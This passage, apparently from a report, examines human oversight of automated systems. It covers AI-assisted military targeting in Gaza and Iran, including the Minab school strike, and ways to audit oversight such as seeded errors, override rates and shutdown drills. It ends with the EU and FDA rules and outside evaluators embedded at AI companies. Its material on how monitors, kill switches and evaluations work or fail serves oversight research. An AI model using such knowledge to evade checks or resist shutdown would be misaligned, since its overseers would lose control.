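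More human involvement carries a risk, because a crew that waits for certainty may die if the missile is real. An air-defence battery can reduce this conflict by adjusting its settings to the threat, firing automatically during a mass attack and requiring human confirmation when many friendly aircraft are flying. This requires someone to notice that the situation has changed and have the authority to switch the settings.

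### The dispute over Lavender

When the targets are people on the ground, an army can partly choose how much time to spend on review. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender in Gaza to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that staff often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They also said the army knew that about 10 percent of the system's identifications were wrong.

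The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definition and the army's own rules. Both sides agree that a database exists but disagree about what it did and how thoroughly people checked its output, and the records that could settle this are secret.

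If the officers' account is right, the software wrongly marked 10 percent of the 37,000 people on the list, or 3,700 people. Spending twenty seconds on each person on the list would take about 206 hours, or five weeks of full-time work for one person. Because the armed groups' fighters are men, checking a target's sex would catch the error when the software had marked a woman, but it would miss nearly every man marked by mistake.

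The officers also said that the army began relying on the lists after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found about 90 percent accuracy. On this account, systemic oversight gave the army an approximate error rate, and the army decided to accept it. A better way of detecting mistakes would not have changed that decision, which was about how many wrongly chosen people the army was willing to kill.

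### The pace of the 2026 Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and proposes how to attack it and with which weapons. Staff can plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic's Claude summarized documents for the system.

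O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 in the first month. A rate of 1,000 targets a day is one every 86 seconds. Twenty reviewers working in parallel around the clock would each have about 29 minutes per target, and filling those 20 positions in eight-hour shifts would take 60 people.

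These figures do not measure the review that took place. Nobody has published the number of reviewers, and several targets may belong to one site that an analyst can assess as a whole. Much of the vetting may have happened years earlier. Former military officials told Albergotti that the United States selects fixed sites in advance, that military lawyers scrutinise the list, and that reviewers look at the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A target could therefore have been studied for days, even though the next one followed 86 seconds later.

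But early vetting is useful only while its findings remain true. An analyst may have studied a building for a week in 2012, and a family may have moved in since. If comparing a new satellite image of a target with an old one takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes 167 hours of work, which 20 analysts could finish in a little over eight hours. For 13,000 targets, they would need four and a half days without a break. So a shortage of time may not have been the reason reviewers missed an outdated target on the first day, though it becomes a more likely explanation as the list grows.

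### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, according to an Associated Press investigation cited in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported 168 dead.

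In March, an official who was not authorised to speak publicly told reporters that a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault, and that a formal investigation would take months (Michigan Public, 2026). By June, the government had said publicly only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Yet the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit, according to an official quoted in an Associated Press account in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to O'Connor.

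The latest official findings come from a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, which in September found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and was not hit by a stray missile or damaged by an attack on the base. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding.

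The attackers could have hit the building deliberately while being mistaken about what it was. Signs of the change had been visible for years. A *Washington Post* analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dates the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and its outdoor play area appears on Google Earth from 2017. An American analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen and the military's systems did not share the information. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* attributes this account to a *Los Angeles Times* report on investigators' findings.

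Three unnamed sources made more serious allegations to CNN, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's target-development software displayed alerts. If they are right, people overrode a correct warning from software, the reverse of the usual picture in which a person catches a machine's mistake. Their account does not establish how many targets carried such a warning. If most did, the alerts would have done little to help reviewers decide which sites to check first.

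Officials quoted in the press also blame over-reliance on AI, but this is much less certain. Albergotti's sources blame the people who compiled the target lists. They say that the base was probably on a list built up over decades, and that AI was mostly for finding unknown or moving targets. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Maven's part in the wider campaign is well documented, but no public evidence shows that it selected the school, or that a person relied on its advice in approving that strike.

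### Whether automation reduces civilian harm

One argument for more automation is that people make deadly mistakes without it. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". Software can check the assumptions about every target without fatigue. Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided the mistake at Minab, because a closer comparison of satellite images, or an internet search, could have revealed the school.

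Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets have become civilian sites. Software compares old and new images, searches public listings, and flags 9 of the 10, along with 5 percent of the valid targets. Reviewers then have about 59 targets to examine. At half an hour each, this takes about 30 hours of work, or an hour and a half for 20 people. Software used in this way can only delay a strike, so its false alarms take up time and may lead to a missed target, but do not kill anyone. The military would still have to require staff to resolve every flag, because the alerts won't protect civilians if staff can skip them for convenience.

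Software that proposes targets can do harm even when it lowers the error rate. If it halves the share of wrong targets but helps an army strike three times as many targets, wrong strikes rise by half. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the systems serve mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review them. Albergotti reports that Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, also sees a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". When review is rushed, approval becomes a formality, and automation bias makes it harder for reviewers to object.

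The evidence on accuracy is old and narrow. Air Force Times reports that, in Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. The software has probably improved since then, but correct identification is not enough. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two passengers, and a third lost an arm. He told the American broadcaster NPR that he and his two friends were farm workers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people misjudged who was in it.

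*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) tells this story and also examines Maven's early use in Somalia, where the analysis found no evidence that the software reduced civilian harm. The military keeps secret which strikes Maven assisted, so outsiders cannot separate the software's effect from the effect of changes in the number or type of strikes. The military could do this itself. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision. He adds that militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

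### What the American rule requires

The US rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the department revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

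The directive sets no minimum review time because what is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. It requires realistic testing, training, and controls that operators can understand. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development and before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this when there is an urgent military need. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the senior review, although the Patriot shootings show that such weapons can also kill the wrong people.

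A program that recommends targets to people is not an autonomous weapon under this definition. An army could therefore comply with the directive's rules on autonomy while its reviewers approved every recommendation after a glance. Other rules still apply, above all the laws of war, which require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. But they set no fixed limit on how old the intelligence may be or how many targets one person may review in an hour.

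No American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm, according to the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). The University of Michigan's hospital could switch off its sepsis alerts within weeks of a change in its patients, but a general halt in the middle of a war would be far riskier because it might expose soldiers to attack. A narrower halt would be less risky. After Minab, commanders could have suspended strikes only on fixed sites whose intelligence nobody had verified within, say, the past year, and continued other strikes while analysts rechecked the list.

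## Testing whether human oversight works

A loan officer's signature on an approval doesn't show that the officer read the application. The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" if the person is actively involved rather than going through a formality, and "effective" if the involvement has a tangible benefit, such as preventing harm. Oversight can be meaningful without being effective, for example if loan officers work hard but never see the document that would reveal a mistake.

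An auditor can test oversight in the six steps below. The first steps require few resources and help explain why oversight fails. The last step, checking whether harm decreased, matters most but is slow and often inconclusive.

### What the overseer can see

An auditor at the bank could take 20 approvals that turned out to be mistakes, open each file as the officer saw it, and look for a fact that should have stopped the loan. The fact might be missing, or in another system that takes five minutes to open. If it was not readily available to the officer in 12 of the 20 cases, telling officers to concentrate harder would not prevent those mistakes.

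Hindsight can distort this test. The auditor knows that each loan went wrong, so the warning signs look clearer than they did at the time. The auditor can reduce this distortion by mixing in 20 sound approvals and asking an officer from another branch, who doesn't know which loans went wrong, to find the problems.

The bank can run this test only if it keeps good enough records. For each case, the software should store the model's version and recommendation, what the screen showed, which documents the officer opened and when, the decision, and the officer's reason. The bank can add the outcome later. In a radiology example by Gaube and colleagues, software records diagnoses and a senior radiologist audits them.

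Recorded times can only prove that an officer did not check an application. An officer who approved 60 applications in ten minutes spent an average of ten seconds on each, which is too short for a real check. But an officer who kept one application open for an hour may have been away from the desk. If managers reward long reviews, officers will leave applications open to lengthen their recorded times.

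### Overrides and other uses of authority

Auditors often ask how many recommendations the reviewers overrode. The answer depends on three things:

override rate = error rate × hit rate + (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate

Here the error rate is the share of the model's recommendations that are wrong. Two very different situations can produce the same override rate.

| | Accurate model, attentive officer | Poor model, inattentive officer |
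|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 1% | 10% |
| Hit rate | 90% | 10% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 1% |
| Override rate | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Errors left in 1,000 cases after review | about 11 | 99 |

Comparing override rates is more informative than looking at a single rate. If the bank assigns applications to its officers at random, a large difference between two officers' override rates cannot come from the model. If one officer's rate drops from 4 to 1 percent while the model and the applicants stay the same, that officer has probably stopped checking.

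The auditor should also ask when someone last withdrew the model or blocked a new version, and what happened to that person afterwards. If nobody has done either in five years, staff may have had no reason to, or may have been afraid to. To help find out which, the auditor can ask staff in confidential interviews whether they ever wanted to stop the system but didn't. The auditor can also count how many overrides a manager later reversed.

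### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake placed among real cases to measure how often reviewers catch mistakes. Airports use this method when they have software add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A bank could create loan applications with known faults, such as a payslip in someone else's name, and have its software block the payment if an officer approves one.

Suppose the bank's officers catch 45 of 60 seeded errors, or 75 percent. The usual formula for a 95 percent interval gives

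0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 60)

or 64 to 86 percent. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives about 63 to 84 percent. To narrow the margin to 5 points either way, the bank would need about 290 seeded errors.

Sixty errors divided among ten officers leaves each with only six to catch, which is far too few to rank them. An officer who catches four of six could have a true hit rate anywhere from 30 to 90 percent.

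The interval accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that the seeded errors are easier to catch than real ones. Suppose 40 of the 60 seeded errors were obvious, such as the wrong name on a payslip, and 20 were subtle, such as overtime counted as regular income, while only one in five of the bank's real errors was obvious.

| | Seeded | Caught | Share of real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 40 | 38 (95%) | 20% |
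| Subtle errors | 20 | 7 (35%) | 80% |
| All | 60 | 45 (75%) | |

The estimated hit rate for real errors is then 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 35 = 47 percent, far below the 63 percent at the bottom of the interval. This estimate is rough, because catching 7 out of 20 subtle errors is consistent with a true hit rate for such errors anywhere from 18 to 57 percent.

Seeded errors tend to be too easy to catch because people can only plant errors they have thought of, and earlier checks have removed many of the obvious real ones. The bank can make the test harder by reusing real mistakes that once got past an officer, with the names changed, but it will still have no examples of mistakes that nobody has found.

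Officers may also be more alert during the test than usual. If one application in 20 contains a seeded error but only one in 200 contains a real one, officers will find mistakes often and keep looking for them. They may learn to recognise the false applications and warn each other. The bank should therefore seed errors sparingly all year and vary them.

An officer who refuses everyone would catch all 60 seeded errors, so the bank also needs the false-alarm rate. It can estimate this by including applications that a thorough second check has found to be sound. The bank should tell officers that it seeds errors, and use the results to improve screens, workloads and training. If it punishes individual officers, they will protect themselves by refusing more applicants.

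### Time to detection and repair

The bank can measure how quickly its engineers deal with faults, but the result depends on when it starts counting. Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 lasted 42 days, from the first misrouted requests until the fix reached all of the company's own platforms. Counting from the start of Anthropic's investigation would have left out about the first three weeks.

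The bank should record separately when the fault began, when someone noticed it, when the harm stopped, and when the bank had put things right for the people affected. In the phone app example, sending the app's applications to loan officers stops new harm within hours, but the bank may need weeks to find and compensate everyone it overcharged.

Average repair times can hide the worst faults. If a bank fixes three faults in 2, 3 and 5 hours and a fourth in 90 days, the median is 4 hours and the mean is about 23 days. Neither figure shows that one fault lasted far longer than the others, so a manager should ask for a list of every serious fault and the number of customers each one affected.

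Better monitoring can make the average time to detection look worse, because the average includes only faults that someone has found. If a new check reveals a fault that began 300 days ago, the average jumps, even though the bank would otherwise not have found the fault at all.

Drills with hidden faults avoid both problems because the auditor knows when each fault began. If the engineers find nine of 12 faults within a day, the auditor should report that result, because an average detection time for the nine would leave out the three they missed.

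### Shutdown drills

In a shutdown drill, the person on duty has to stop the model and switch to the fallback. The drill shows whether that person knows the procedure, has the right password and can act without waiting for a manager. It also shows whether the stop works everywhere. For example, the bank might switch off the model on its own website and find that a partner's website still shows offers the model calculated earlier.

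A short drill shows whether staff can switch the model off, but tells the bank little about how well they can cope without it. At half an hour per application, ten officers can handle 160 of the bank's 500 daily applications. After a one-hour drill, about 40 applications are waiting, and the model can clear them in seconds once it is back on. If the model has to stay off for five working days, 1,700 applicants are left waiting.

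Drills also go better than real emergencies if everyone knows the date and the best engineer is on duty. An unannounced drill on a Sunday night is more realistic, but it delays real customers. The bank can first practise on a copy of the system, then stop the live model in one region, and then try a complete shutdown at a quiet time. Each drill should end with a restart, because staff who have never tested one have another reason to hesitate before stopping the model.

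### Whether harm fell

Effective oversight reduces harm, but harm can also fall for other reasons. If loan defaults decline in the year after a bank introduces human review, the cause may be an improving economy. Complaints are no better as a measure, because they also fall when customers cannot find the complaint form.

The most reliable test is to choose at random which approvals the officers review and which take effect immediately. Suppose 5 percent of loans go bad without review and 4 percent with it. The bank would need about 5,300 loans in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. It makes that many loans in little more than a month, but it then has to wait a year or more for the outcomes. It also has to count the creditworthy applicants whom officers refused.

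A hospital cannot leave dangerous decisions unreviewed for the sake of an experiment, but it can compare two forms of review or introduce review in one department after another in random order.

Neither method works for rare disasters. If an organisation has a catastrophic failure once in ten years on average, the chance of having none in three years is 74 percent, even if its oversight is useless. Three years without a failure is therefore almost no evidence that oversight works, and the organisation has to rely on near misses, seeded errors and drills.

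### What the EU AI Act requires

Three articles of the EU AI Act set out oversight duties for high-risk systems. The provider is the organisation that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the one that uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own loan model is both provider and deployer.

| Article | Who must comply | Main duties | What an auditor could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
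| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice anomalies, resist automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system | A demonstration by an ordinary officer, including a stop |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need, monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, and keep its logs | Names, workloads, seeded-error results and a record of past stops |
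| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, following a written plan | The plan, the latest analysis and the changes it led to |

None of these articles sets a minimum hit rate or requires seeded errors. An organisation could train its reviewers, give them a stop button and keep complete records, and the reviewers could still miss most mistakes.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The minimum is too short for a lender, since defaults take a year or more to appear. A bank that deleted its logs after six months could never check whether its officers' overrides had been right. The Act has banks keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires, and lets them meet its monitoring duty by following the financial rules on internal governance.

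According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed fields, such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

The start date for Article 72 is less clear because it is in a different chapter of the Act from Articles 14 and 26. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists the article's monitoring duty as applying to AI in some regulated products since 2 August 2026, two years before the other duties for those products. A manufacturer would be wise to have its monitoring plan ready now.

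The amendment also lets makers of regulated products test high-risk AI in real-world conditions, subject to safeguards, according to its text on EUR-Lex. Before a hospital relies on doctors to catch the system's mistakes, such a trial could measure how many they catch.

### American rules for medical devices that change

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This would make frequent retraining impractical, so since December 2022 section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan". The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

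Under FDA guidance from August 2025, a plan for changing AI software should describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that finds bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it each year on images from new scanners. The plan could allow a release only if the new version finds at least 92 percent of bleeds overall and at least 88 percent for each type of scanner. An auditor can compare every later version with these minimums, which the manufacturer had to choose before it knew the results.

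The plan covers changes the manufacturer makes, so it may not reveal the problem if a hospital buys a different scanner and the unchanged software starts to miss bleeds. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to, but someone first has to connect a patient's injury with the software. That connection is more likely if reviewers routinely record the model's misses.

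### Outside assessors and what they may publish

An organisation that tests its own oversight has an interest in good results. Outside assessors have less reason to be lenient, but they depend on the organisation for access. When the exams regulator Ofqual used its grading algorithm in 2020, the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it. The EDPS reports that the society faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

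In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that outside assessors would work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some evidence about safety is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, so the company lets evaluators see it and publish their conclusions. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of AI models go wrong and who hold no shares in the company they assess. Its main evaluator is METR, a nonprofit, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms of the arrangement.

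OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them have described their terms, Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six weeks, from early December | Six people for four months |
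| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many transcripts. OpenAI decides on further requests | Training, tests and internal use of models, within an agreed scope |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work |

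The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious of these limits. Outsiders can test a released model themselves, but they have no other way to learn about an unreleased one. The OpenAI board committee that oversees safety will get Transluce's complete findings, so people with authority over the company can still learn of a serious problem, but the public would not hear of it from Transluce's report.

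Redactions do less damage if the assessor can describe their effect. Transluce is allowed to state publicly whether OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions, and will report which requests for access OpenAI declined. METR had a similar right in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. So an assessor with deep access can publicly disagree with the company it assesses, though readers still have to take the assessor's word for what the redacted evidence contained.

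Delaying publication can also weaken a report. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. This is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but harder to justify for a finding that reviewers miss most mistakes. Without a fixed end date, the company could use the delay to suppress a report.

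OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Transluce states that its access is not comparable to that. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. She says employees "tell you what you're missing". Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

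Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. The companies still set the terms. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, although Transluce takes no payment for the pilot. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and independence.

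Even with complete access, testers would still have to decide what to test. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare and that testing a model alone can miss the effect of the software around it. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk about auditing because AI companies rarely make structured safety claims that anyone could verify or refute.

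The bank could make such claims about its loan model today, for example that officers catch at least 60 percent of subtle seeded errors while wrongly refusing no more than 2 percent of sound applicants, and that the engineer on duty can stop the model within 15 minutes at any hour. An outside assessor could choose which errors to seed and which night to test the shutdown, then publish the results.
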